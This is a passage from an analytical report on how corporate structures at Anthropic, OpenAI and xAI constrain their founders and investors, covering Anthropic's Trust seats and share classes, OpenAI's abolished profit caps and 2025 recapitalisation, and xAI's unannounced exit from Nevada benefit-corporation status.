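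The Trust can be certain of three directors and can prevent the founders from choosing a fourth on their own. This gives it more influence than an ordinary shareholder with three seats would have, because nobody can outvote it in the elections for those seats. But it does not have an independent majority in the usual sense, because the trustees cannot guarantee the fourth vote needed to dismiss a chief executive or stop a launch.

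The Trust's three directors may be better able to defend the Trust than to direct the company. If changes to the Trust's charter rights still require approval from 75% of the board, a board of seven needs six votes to pass one, so any two of the Trust's directors could block it. The final charter's version of this requirement therefore matters as much as the number of seats.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trustees

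Mowshowitz claims in a list of takeaways that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help, but the list gives no percentage and does not identify the relevant clause.

The filing's cover is consistent with his reading but doesn't prove it. Anthropic created Class E stock for employees other than the founders, gave it no economic value and restricted its votes to "certain limited matters". A company has little reason to create such a class unless some decisions require the employees' separate consent, and changing the Trust is an obvious candidate. But the cover doesn't list the matters, instead referring investors to a later section on the company's capital stock. Libnanews adds only that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment.

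Mowshowitz's claim is therefore plausible, but the vote required is unconfirmed, and both the size of the majority and the way Anthropic counts it matter. According to Financial Express, each founder holds about 1.6% of the total vote through personal Class A shares after the offering, or 11.2% for all seven. With the Class F share, they can cast about 61.3% of general votes if they all agree.

If an override required 85% of general votes, as the combined vote did under the 2024 certificate, the founders would need another 23.7 percentage points, or about 61% of the votes they did not hold. They would have to persuade many outside investors, who might well resist giving management still more power. If the override instead required the consent of the Class F share and a majority of Class E, the founders would only have to persuade their own staff, and outside investors would have no say.

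Employees could be a check on management. Many understand the technology better than investors do, and some would notice if management were removing the Trust to get a dangerous model released. But they also depend on management for their jobs and may own stock that would rise in value if the model launched. How Anthropic distributes the Class E shares would affect the balance between these pressures. One share per person would give a junior safety researcher the same vote as a senior manager, while a distribution by rank would favour the people closest to the founders.

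The Trust's directors could oppose a charter amendment, but a change to the trust agreement might bypass them. Until the procedure is public, outsiders can't assume either that the founders can dismiss the trustees at will or that the trustees are secure.

### What happens when a special share ends

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. In October, Lichtenberg reported that it would disappear after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in Founder LLC. Libnanews describes a slower process in the final prospectus, in which Anthropic takes back the share without payment 450 days after that 90-day period ends. On that account, Founder LLC could keep the share for about a year and a half after the number of founders in it fell below three. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the share.

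Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the directors outside the Trust's control. The Standard reports that the board would be split into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. An investor who bought most of the Class A shares could replace only the directors whose terms were ending that year, and the Trust's directors would remain even after all the others had been replaced. Staggered boards are a common defence against hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about the wrong people controlling powerful AI.

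Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That seems likely if the Trust keeps its power to appoint directors and no other group takes over the founders' role in overruling it. If Class A shareholders took over that role, the investor override that worried Stein-Perlman in 2024 would return, possibly long after the current trustees had left.

The Class T share has no expiry date. Under the September 2026 certificate, stockholders could not convert it without the Trust's consent. The filing nevertheless provides for cases in which the share ceases to exist or passes to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. The Standard reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose in such cases. They would therefore keep the balancing duty, but the Trust would no longer choose the people who apply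 it.

### From investors to founders

Critics in 2024 worried mainly that investors would override the trustees to protect their profits. That worry now has much less basis. According to Financial Express, each founder held between 3.6% and 3.7% of Class A stock before the offering, or roughly a quarter for all seven. If the 2024 rule had still applied to those votes, the founders could have blocked an 85% majority. Since the offering, outside investors have held about 38.7% of general votes, so they cannot pass even an ordinary resolution without the founders.

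Investors still have some influence over the trustees. Large stockholders may be able to sue to enforce the trust agreement, and companies such as Amazon and Google, whose Class N shares carry no general votes, can put pressure on Anthropic through their commercial relationships with it. Neither route lets investors simply vote out a troublesome trustee, as Stein-Perlman had feared they could.

The worry about founders has grown. In 2024, the founders already had a separate veto over one route for changing the Trust, and Dario and Daniela Amodei sat on the board. The founders have since gained a permanent majority of general votes and the power to decide three board elections, and they probably have a say over the Trust's fourth seat. If Mowshowitz is right, they also need only their employees' support to overrule the trustees.

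Anthropic could answer that its founders are safer guardians than investors. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and they created the Trust voluntarily. The pledge reduces their financial interest but still leaves it large. Dario Amodei was due to hold about 237 million shares immediately after the offering, and the 20% he has not pledged would be worth about $3.9 billion at the offer price of $83.

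Founders may also resist a trustee for reasons other than money. They may believe that their company has to stay ahead of less careful rivals, or trust their own judgment of a model they built. Anthropic described the Trust as a way to hold the company to its mission. When that matters most, the seven founders may be the people who need to be held to it, and shielding the trustees from investors doesn't protect them from the founders.

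## How OpenAI's profit caps and nonprofit control were changed

OpenAI's nonprofit, which is meant to protect the company's mission, agreed to the main change itself. In October 2025 its board gave up the profit caps and accepted ordinary shares instead. The nonprofit kept the right to choose the company's directors. Critics of Anthropic have a different worry, that founders or investors could overrule the body meant to protect its mission.

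### The design of 2019

OpenAI set up a for-profit limited partnership, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The nonprofit ran the partnership as general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners who shared in the returns. OpenAI (2019) called this hybrid a "capped-profit" company.

Other rules also put the mission first. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, took priority over their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors or employees.

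First-round investors, who included Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive at most 100 times their investment. Microsoft was not part of that round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. Each investor negotiated its own cap, and OpenAI expected the caps to fall as it made progress.

In *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Zach Stein-Perlman collected the public information about the cap and found that Sam Altman had described it in 2021 as "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap on new investments. The well-known cap of 100 times the investment therefore applied only to the earliest of many private contracts. OpenAI did not publish a list of the caps, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, complained in 2025 that the size of the cap was "not transparent".

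OpenAI also had not promised to keep the profit caps. In its announcement, it committed "legally and personally" to the mission but warned that it might update its structure as the world changed.

### What the cap meant for a $10 million stake

TechCrunch illustrated the cap at the time with a $10 million investment, which would have to return $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from it. The article reported a worry that OpenAI might end up no different from other AI start-ups, and that worry was justified for any outcome short of spectacular success.

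The table compares three sets of terms for the same $10 million stake. News outlets reported in 2023 that the profit cap would rise every year, and the middle column uses the level it would have reached after ten rises, 619 times the stake.

| Total return on the stake | Cap of 100 times | Cap of 619 times | Ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Investor $500 million, nonprofit nothing | Investor $500 million, nonprofit nothing | Investor $500 million |
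| $3 billion | Investor $1 billion, nonprofit $2 billion | Investor $3 billion, nonprofit nothing | Investor $3 billion |
| $10 billion | Investor $1 billion, nonprofit $9 billion | Investor $6.19 billion, nonprofit $3.81 billion | Investor $10 billion |

The nonprofit would have started to receive money much sooner under the lower caps on later investors. For example, if a $10 million investment capped at eight times returned $500 million, the investor would keep $80 million and the nonprofit would receive $420 million. The nonprofit's total potential gain depended on how much was invested at each cap, which outsiders could not see.

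### The reported rise of 20% a year

In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Stein-Perlman cites both and adds that OpenAI had not discussed or acknowledged the change. Reports from two reputable outlets are reasonable evidence, although one may have relied on the other or both on the same source. Without the partnership agreement, outsiders cannot confirm the clause or tell whether it also covered investors with lower caps.

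If the rises compounded, the cap after *n* of them would be:

cap = 100 × 1.2ⁿ

A cap of 100 times the investment, rising 20% a year, would reach about 249 times after five rises, 619 after ten and 3,834 after twenty. If each rise instead added 20% of the original cap, it would reach only 300 times after ten. "20% a year" normally means compounding, but the difference is large enough that the exact wording would matter.

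Any stake that keeps growing will eventually reach a fixed cap, but it will reach a cap that rises by 20% a year only if it grows faster than that. For example, a stake worth half its cap when the increases begin would take nearly nine years to reach the cap if it grew by 30% a year, and would never reach it if it grew by 20%.

However, the cap never reached 619. OpenAI abolished it in October 2025, so if the first rise took effect that January, the limit had reached only 120. The reported change matters mainly as evidence of how the constraint worked. If the reports are right, OpenAI agreed to loosen its best-known limit on profit without telling the public, while outsiders still gave it credit for the original version. This fits the charge of governance-washing better than any other change to the caps, including their abolition, which OpenAI announced openly.

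### From giving up control to keeping it

In September 2024 Altman told staff that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the following year. OpenAI first publicly confirmed a plan on 27 December, in a blog post about becoming "more than a lab and a startup". According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's structure was making it harder to raise more money. By then the nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled another for-profit company.

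According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's proposal would have turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) free of the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have sold its control and other assets for shares and used the proceeds for separate charitable projects, becoming a rich charity with no say over how OpenAI built or released AI.

Former employees, charities and other critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general's offices. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) still maintained in a letter to California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and that many of its critics' legal arguments failed once the facts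 were clear.

The reversal restored the nonprofit's control but not its claim on excess profits. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps, and Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, would not tell reporters how large a stake the nonprofit would get in return, according to O'Brien and Beaty. The columnist Parmy Olson noticed this immediately and suggested in *Is it a non-profit or for-profit?* (2025) that investors might be cheering the most.

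The size of the nonprofit's stake was still open to negotiation after the public argument about control had largely ended. Later in 2025, before the deal closed, OpenAI said the stake would be worth more than $100 billion and would grow with the company. It also promised that the mission would always guide decisions about safety.

### What the nonprofit received in October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. After obtaining conditions, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

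According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Everyone now owned the same ordinary stock, so investors whose returns had been capped could share in any future increase in value without limit.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The Foundation's stake implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion at closing, so if the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than about $5 trillion for the Foundation to get shares under the warrant. OpenAI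 will probably issue many more shares, which would raise that threshold.

OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant". Without the number of shares or the formula, an outsider cannot calculate what the warrant would pay at, say, twenty times the original price.

The Foundation became far wealthier on paper in 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. The nonprofit began the year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with equity of about $140.2 billion and rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares, presumably the warrant. It awarded about $41 million in grants during the year.

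Taylor argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most work. He announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. Under the old terms, the nonprofit might have waited many years for investors to reach their caps and might never have received anything. But its new wealth is mostly shares in one private company, and it will have to sell some of them or borrow against them to spend on that scale.

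New investment has already diluted the Foundation's stake. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the Foundation bought none of those shares and no other share issue diluted its stake, its 26% fell to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the round raised the stake's value to over $180 billion. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, the same holding would be worth about $275 billion.

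Owning so much stock also changes the Foundation's incentives. Under the old caps, the nonprofit lost nothing from a modest fall in OpenAI's value unless investors were on course to exceed their limits, but now every fall reduces its endowment. If a safety delay cut the share price by 5%, the Foundation would lose nearly $14 billion on paper. OpenAI sees this as an advantage, describing it as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". It also creates a conflict of interest, because the Foundation may have to slow growth to protect the mission.

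### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation alone holds special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time, whatever percentage of the shares it owns. In principle, this makes the Foundation stronger than Anthropic's Trust, which can be certain of only three of seven board seats.

Not For Private Gain, the coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, describes the Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors as non-exclusive, so others may be able to dismiss them too. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

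The main difficulty with these powers is that most of the people who would use them also sit on the company's board. By late 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors served on both boards. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, removing the company's directors takes six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need at least four of the directors who serve on both boards to vote with them.

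OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because two separate boards could give the chief executive contradictory instructions, and directors who attend the company's meetings learn things that outside overseers might miss. But the same people now owe duties to both a charity and a company with profit-seeking shareholders.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a review critics published a year after the deal, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The agreement with California required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. Two other directors who joined in July 2026, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards.

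The review also describes conflicts of interest that fully separating the boards would not remove. It reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, and that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras. As OpenAI described it, the 2019 rule on directors' stakes covered only holdings in OpenAI's own partnership, so it would not have addressed stakes in a supplier either.

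Christiano's appointment is some evidence against the view that the Foundation only picks people who agree with management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by its "externally verifiable behavior and results". However, he is one of eleven directors and cannot win a board vote alone.

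Jesse Fried, the Harvard professor who thinks guardians can be too powerful, sees the same arrangement differently. He told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are not really more constrained than the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. He doesn't expect the current members to do anything drastic, but thinks their successors may be less agreeable, as happened at Ben & Jerry's.

OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried considers this "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. The change in the company's duties seems more important. Investors in the 2019 partnership had accepted that the charter always came before their returns. A PBC's directors instead have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, unless a stricter rule applies, such as the one OpenAI promised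 for safety decisions.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The harshest critics say that the restructuring transferred a huge asset from the public to investors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* argues that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and was left with 26%. He compares the result to a mugging in which the victim talks the mugger down to half the money, but concedes that the December 2024 plan would have been far worse.

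OpenAI answers that the nonprofit kept control and became one of the best-resourced charities in the world. Both sides can be right about the facts, because OpenAI compares the nonprofit's new stake with the money it had in the bank, while Mowshowitz compares the stake with what the nonprofit might eventually have received.

A simple model shows where the two comparisons part. Let *V* be the total amount OpenAI eventually pays out, and *C* the most that all the capped investors and employees could receive between them. If they reach their caps together, the nonprofit would get:

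- under the old terms, *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is less than *C*;
- under the new terms, 0.26 × *V*, leaving out the warrant and later dilution.

The two are equal when *V* is about 1.35 times *C*. If OpenAI's total payouts end up below that level, the nonprofit gains from the exchange, and if they end up above it, the nonprofit loses. Suppose the capped claims came to $1 trillion in all:

| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms |
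|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit gave up most of its share in OpenAI's greatest possible successes in exchange for a guaranteed share in any success. That trade could be sensible for an ordinary charity, which needs reliable funding, but it is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's 2019 reason for the caps. OpenAI said then that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. If it created 100 times as much as it owed, the nonprofit would have been entitled to 99% of that value.

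The warrant gives some of this back. It pays out only if the company becomes extremely valuable, which is also when the old claim would have been worth most. How much it gives back depends on a formula OpenAI has not published.

If the reported annual rises in the profit caps had applied to every investor for ten years, $1 trillion of capped claims would have grown to about $6.2 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received nothing from a total of $5 trillion. A critic who believes the reports therefore has to put a lower value on what the nonprofit lost in 2025, because some of the loss had already occurred in 2023.

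Investors set a price for the shares whenever they buy more, although one funding round is only a rough guide to what a very large holder could get by selling. Nobody outside OpenAI can put a comparable figure on the nonprofit's old claim, because that would require the individual caps, the terms of any increases, the amount each investor put in and a forecast of how likely OpenAI is to become worth many trillions of dollars. OpenAI says that the nonprofit's directors took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, but its account of the structure includes no estimate of what the nonprofit gave up.

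Control is even harder to price. A buyer would normally pay extra for the right to appoint a whole board, but the Foundation is supposed to use that right for humanity's benefit, and a market price wouldn't reflect that purpose. The right's value depends on whether the directors would ever use it against the company's financial interests.

### Whether a cap that never paid out was a constraint

Some critics conclude that OpenAI's profit caps were never a limit at all, because the company removed them before they took effect. They are probably right about payments to investors, since OpenAI was spending more than it earned and had little profit to distribute.

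The caps may nevertheless have been close to limiting investors' returns. Suppose the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion. Without dilution, they would have reached the cap of 100 times their money at a valuation of $300 billion, which OpenAI reported in early 2025. At that October's valuation of $500 billion, they would have had about 167 times their money, or about 83 times if later rounds had halved their percentage. The actual entry price and dilution are private, but on plausible figures OpenAI lifted the cap at about the time it began to limit the value of the earliest shares.

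The caps probably also made fundraising harder before any investor reached them, since investors pay less for a share with capped returns or demand a higher cap. However, there is no sign that the caps made OpenAI more careful about safety.

The two complaints about the cap are compatible if critics distinguish between its two functions. The cap may have done very little to restrain OpenAI's behavior, but as a claim on future profits it could still have been worth a great deal, even while those profits were uncertain. Critics contradict themselves only if they say both that the cap was worthless and that the public lost a fortune when it was removed.

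The episode is strong evidence for the critics' argument about amendment. The nonprofit's own directors were best placed to defend its financial claim, but they agreed to exchange it when the company needed capital, and investors had every reason to consent. Outside pressure preserved the nonprofit's control in 2025, which suggests that this control, backed by a public official, was harder to remove than the profit caps, which were written into private contracts.

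### The plan to list shares

OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for an IPO in June 2026. It said it had not decided when to go public and that "it may be a while", because some of what it wanted to do would be easier as a private company. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, wrote that the conversion to a PBC had prepared the way for an IPO and that the nonprofit still "technically" controlled the company.

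OpenAI later postponed the offering. On 4 November 2026 Brockman told a conference that he thought the company would be ready to go public in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Two days later OpenAI raised about $11 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying Bloomberg, says OpenAI had first sought at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion but scaled back as AI shares fell.

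A weaker market could lead OpenAI to seek changes to the remaining constraint. IPO investors would own shares in a company whose directors they could not elect, and they might pay less for that reason. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. He was speculating, and no such request is publicly known.

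According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general will receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, so OpenAI could not make such a change secretly. The nonprofit's directors would also have to give up their right to appoint the company's board, and nine of the eleven would also be directors of the company seeking the money.

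## xAI's unannounced exit from benefit-corporation status

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave up its benefit-corporation status in May 2024, and the public found out more than a year later. Unlike OpenAI, which has to notify Delaware's attorney general before it makes a significant change to its governance, xAI had no such official to notify.

### About a year as a benefit corporation

Nevada's records show that xAI began as an ordinary company, though many accounts say that Musk founded it as a benefit corporation. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal, shows that X.AI Corp. filed standard for-profit articles of incorporation on 9 March 2023 and had not amended them by 14 April. Future of Life Institute (2026), relying on research by the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), dates the change to benefit-corporation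 status to April. If both are right, xAI made the change in the second half of that month.

xAI's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment" overall. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2013) requires every benefit corporation in the state to pursue a general public benefit, which it defines in almost the same words. The law also lets a company name a specific benefit, such as advancing knowledge, but press accounts of xAI's filing quote only the general one. Anthropic's charter at least mentions advanced AI, but an xAI director who wanted to delay a dangerous model would have found nothing about AI in the company's purpose as reported.

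The press noticed xAI's benefit-corporation status only in late December 2023, when The Information reported it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* traced the story to a Nevada filing from late November. The Decoder described the status as a commitment to operate in the interests of everyone the company dealt with. Gizmodo joked that every AI start-up had a weird structure that "benefits society".

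By 9 May 2024 the status was gone. CNBC broke the news on 25 August 2025, using records that LASST had found. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarises CNBC's report, says the filings with Nevada's secretary of state show that xAI repealed the status that May. In the fifteen months between the exit and the report, people on every side continued to describe xAI as a benefit corporation:

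- In November 2024, Musk's amended complaint against OpenAI listed xAI among the plaintiffs as "a Nevada benefit corporation".
- In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) called it a public benefit corporation in its counterclaims.
- In May 2025, Fortune (2025) named it alongside Anthropic as a company that had chosen the form. The same month Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, described it as "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk to help accelerate scientific research via AI".
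- In July 2025, Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed it as a benefit corporation in its safety index.

TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status* reports that LASST alleged xAI had used the status to project a good image. xAI did not respond to questions about the change. Three days after CNBC's report, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in a trade-secrets lawsuit against Xuechen Li described the company only as "a Nevada corporation". This may have been a correction, but the wording is weak evidence of one because a benefit corporation is also a Nevada corporation.

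LASST is not a neutral party. It later filed a court brief opposing xAI's challenge to a California law on disclosing AI training data (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). Anyone can still check the state filings behind its central finding, but its interpretation of xAI's motives is more open to doubt.

### What Nevada asked of xAI

Nevada's balancing duty is looser than Delaware's. Directors must consider how their decisions affect shareholders, employees, customers, the community, the environment and the company's ability to achieve its public purpose. They need not give any of these priority unless the company has said it will put a specific benefit first. Directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to help, and they are not liable for damages if the company fails to create any public benefit.

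The annual benefit report is a more definite obligation. In it, the company must describe what it did for the public and assess its social and environmental performance against an independent body's standard. The board must also state whether, in its opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose. The company must send the report to every shareholder and post it on its website, though it can leave out financial and proprietary information.

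The statute requires the company to assess itself against an outside standard, and expressly does not require anyone to audit or certify the result. The Decoder overstated this requirement when it reported that an outsider would assess xAI's compliance every year.

MediaPost reports that xAI failed to deliver the annual reports required of benefit corporations. Since xAI held the status for little more than a year, it may have missed only one. Each report is due within 120 days of the end of the financial year, or whenever the company sends shareholders another annual report. If xAI's financial year ended on 31 December 2023, the 120 days ended on 29 April 2024, and xAI no longer had the status by 9 May.

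That timing is suggestive, but xAI could have sent a report to its shareholders without posting it. It would still have been required to publish the report, so on the available evidence it broke the one rule that outsiders could easily have checked, which is a case of policy–practice decoupling.

Nobody outside the company could have sued xAI over the missing report. Nevada lets such a claim be brought by the company, its directors, shareholders with at least 2% of a class of shares, large owners of a parent company, and anyone the company's articles or bylaws authorise. The attorney general is not among them. A court that finds an unjustified breach may award the claimant's legal costs, but the company pays no damages for failing to create a public benefit.

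### How a company leaves

To give up benefit-corporation status, a Nevada company amends its articles of incorporation to delete the statement that it is a benefit corporation. The amendment requires a "minimum status vote" under the statute, which is at least two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of shares. Shareholders who normally have no vote must be allowed to vote on it. The same vote is required for a merger that would end the status and for an unusual sale of substantially all the company's property.

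Chapter 78B does not require the company to announce its exit. The amendment goes into the state's records, where anyone can find it by looking up the company, but someone who already believes xAI is a benefit corporation has no reason to look.

The exit was therefore hidden from the public but probably not from xAI's owners. If the company followed the law, holders of two-thirds of every class of shares approved the change. Press accounts do not give the vote count or the number of shareholders. In a private company, a few investors can often supply all the votes without having to explain the decision publicly.

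Delaware set a similar threshold until 2020. A conventional company needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to become a PBC, and a PBC needed the same to stop being one. Shareholders who objected could also claim appraisal rights, which force a company to buy out dissenters at a fair price. According to a law-firm note on JD Supra, these rights may have deterred companies from converting, because a company could end up owing cash to everyone who objected.

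The Delaware General Assembly removed both obstacles with *House Bill No. 341* (2020), which the governor signed on 16 July that year. Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) report that the vote required to adopt or drop benefit-corporation status fell to a majority of outstanding shares. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) confirms that the bill also ended the appraisal rights tied to conversion. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020) presents the change as another reason for companies to choose Delaware, whose rules were already lighter than those of most states.

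| | Nevada | Delaware before July 2020 | Delaware since July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote needed to leave | Two-thirds of every class and series | Two-thirds of outstanding voting stock | Majority of outstanding voting stock |
| Buyout for shareholders who object | Chapter 78B offers it on entry but not on exit | Available | No longer available for conversion |

Suppose a company has 90 million common shares and 10 million preferred shares, each with one vote. In Delaware, the holders of just over 50 million common shares can now end its PBC status without any preferred votes, unless the charter gives preferred shareholders a separate vote. In Nevada, the company needs 60 million common votes and about 6.7 million preferred votes, so an investor with 3.4 million preferred shares, or 3.4% of the company, could block the exit.

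xAI's benefit-corporation status was formally harder to give up than Delaware's equivalent. The high shareholder-approval threshold did not prevent the exit, because it protects a mission only if some shareholder wants to defend it. Delaware's reform made the form easier for sincere companies to adopt, as its supporters intended, partly by making the commitment easier to withdraw.

### What fifteen months of silence reveals

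The mistaken descriptions of xAI as a benefit corporation show how little people rely on legal status when they decide what kind of company they are dealing with. OpenAI's lawyers repeated the error even though they had good reason to check. Musk had accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of betraying its charitable mission, and OpenAI could have embarrassed him by showing that xAI had dropped its own public commitment six months before joining the case.

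CNBC called the retreat "so secretive that even his attorney appeared to be unaware of the change". Ignorance is the most likely explanation for Toberoff's statement. A lawyer who knew the truth would have taken a pointless risk by misdescribing his client to a federal court, since his opponents could look up the company's status. xAI is still responsible for the error, because it was a party to the case and knew what it had filed in Nevada. Whether or not anyone planned it, the error gave the company a more sympathetic description than it was entitled to in a dispute about public-spirited AI.

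xAI's exit fits one version of the governance-washing charge, that a company drops a constraint and still presents itself as bound by it. xAI gives critics a clearer example than OpenAI, which abolished its profit caps openly, or Anthropic, which has announced or filed most of the publicly known changes to its Trust.

The case is much weaker evidence that Musk or his colleagues meant to mislead people in 2023. Neither LASST's findings nor the press accounts include an email, a draft or testimony from that spring showing that they expected to drop the status. The early silence counts slightly against the idea, because a company that adopted the form for its reputation would normally tell people about it, and the first press reports came about eight months later and relied on a state filing. The records would look the same if Musk had lost interest in the form, or if a lawyer had recommended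 it at the start and somebody else had recommended removing it.

### Why drop a status that costs nothing?

A defender of benefit status could argue that it must have placed some burden on xAI, or the company would not have gone to the trouble of holding a vote and filing an amendment to remove it.

This argument has some merit, because the annual report would have required xAI to assess its own effect on the environment against a third-party standard just as it was building a large data centre. According to MediaPost, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its site in Memphis, Tennessee, a month after giving up benefit-corporation status. By August 2025, the promised pollution controls were not in place, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was suing the company over alleged violations of the Clean Air Act.

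MediaPost links the two events, saying that without the designation xAI "changed its environmental approach", but their sequence does not establish a causal link. Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must consider the local environment, but they can do so and still install the turbines. The status might have forced xAI to address Memphis in writing, though it would probably not have stopped the turbines.

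Keeping benefit-corporation status could also have complicated deals, because any merger that ended the status would have needed approval from two-thirds of every class of shares, and a small group of preferred investors could have held it up. By leaving early, xAI removed that possible veto before it merged with Musk's social media company X and was absorbed into his rocket company SpaceX. The order of events does not show that anyone had those mergers in mind in May 2024. A commentary on Mondaq asked whether investors in companies like xAI were overlooking the risks of the benefit form, so some investors may simply have preferred a conventional company.

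So the status was probably some burden to xAI. But writing a report and holding a vote are administrative tasks, and a company can find them irritating even if they never change a decision about AI. The reply would be stronger if leaving had had serious drawbacks, but the exit brought xAI no bad publicity for fifteen months. With so little to deter xAI from leaving, even a minor inconvenience is enough to explain the exit.

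### Why Anthropic and OpenAI could not leave so quietly

Delaware's statute would let Anthropic give up PBC status by a lower shareholder vote than Nevada required of xAI, unless Anthropic's charter sets a higher threshold. The founders could supply the statutory majority themselves if conversion counts as a general matter. But the board would ordinarily have to propose the change first, so the founders would need the support of at least one director they had not elected.

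Anthropic could not give up its benefit-corporation status unnoticed. The Trust's directors would learn of the proposal through the board, and a listed company would have to put it to a shareholder vote that journalists and investors could follow. Publicity would make the company defend its decision while there was still time to change it, though it would not give anyone a veto.

OpenAI would face more formal obstacles to such an exit, because both its Foundation and the attorney general could oppose it. xAI had no comparable trustee, nonprofit parent or supervising official, so its exit is most relevant to PBCs and benefit corporations that have nothing else to protect their missions.

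### Inside SpaceX

xAI did not restore its benefit status when it merged with X. By the end of April 2026 it belonged to SpaceX, and Malay Mail's *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* (2026) described it as recently absorbed. A law-class presentation by Gadinis (2026), the Berkeley professor who defends benefit charters, lists it as a standard corporation. If xAI adopted a public purpose again, its directors would still answer to SpaceX, much as the Ben & Jerry's board had to live with Unilever.

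Musk testified that April at the trial of his suit against OpenAI. Local News Matters reports that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, he confirmed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI are all for-profit. That was accurate but did not establish whether xAI had given up its benefit-corporation status in Nevada, since benefit corporations are also for-profit. Asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to develop advanced AI, Musk said he had created one, OpenAI.

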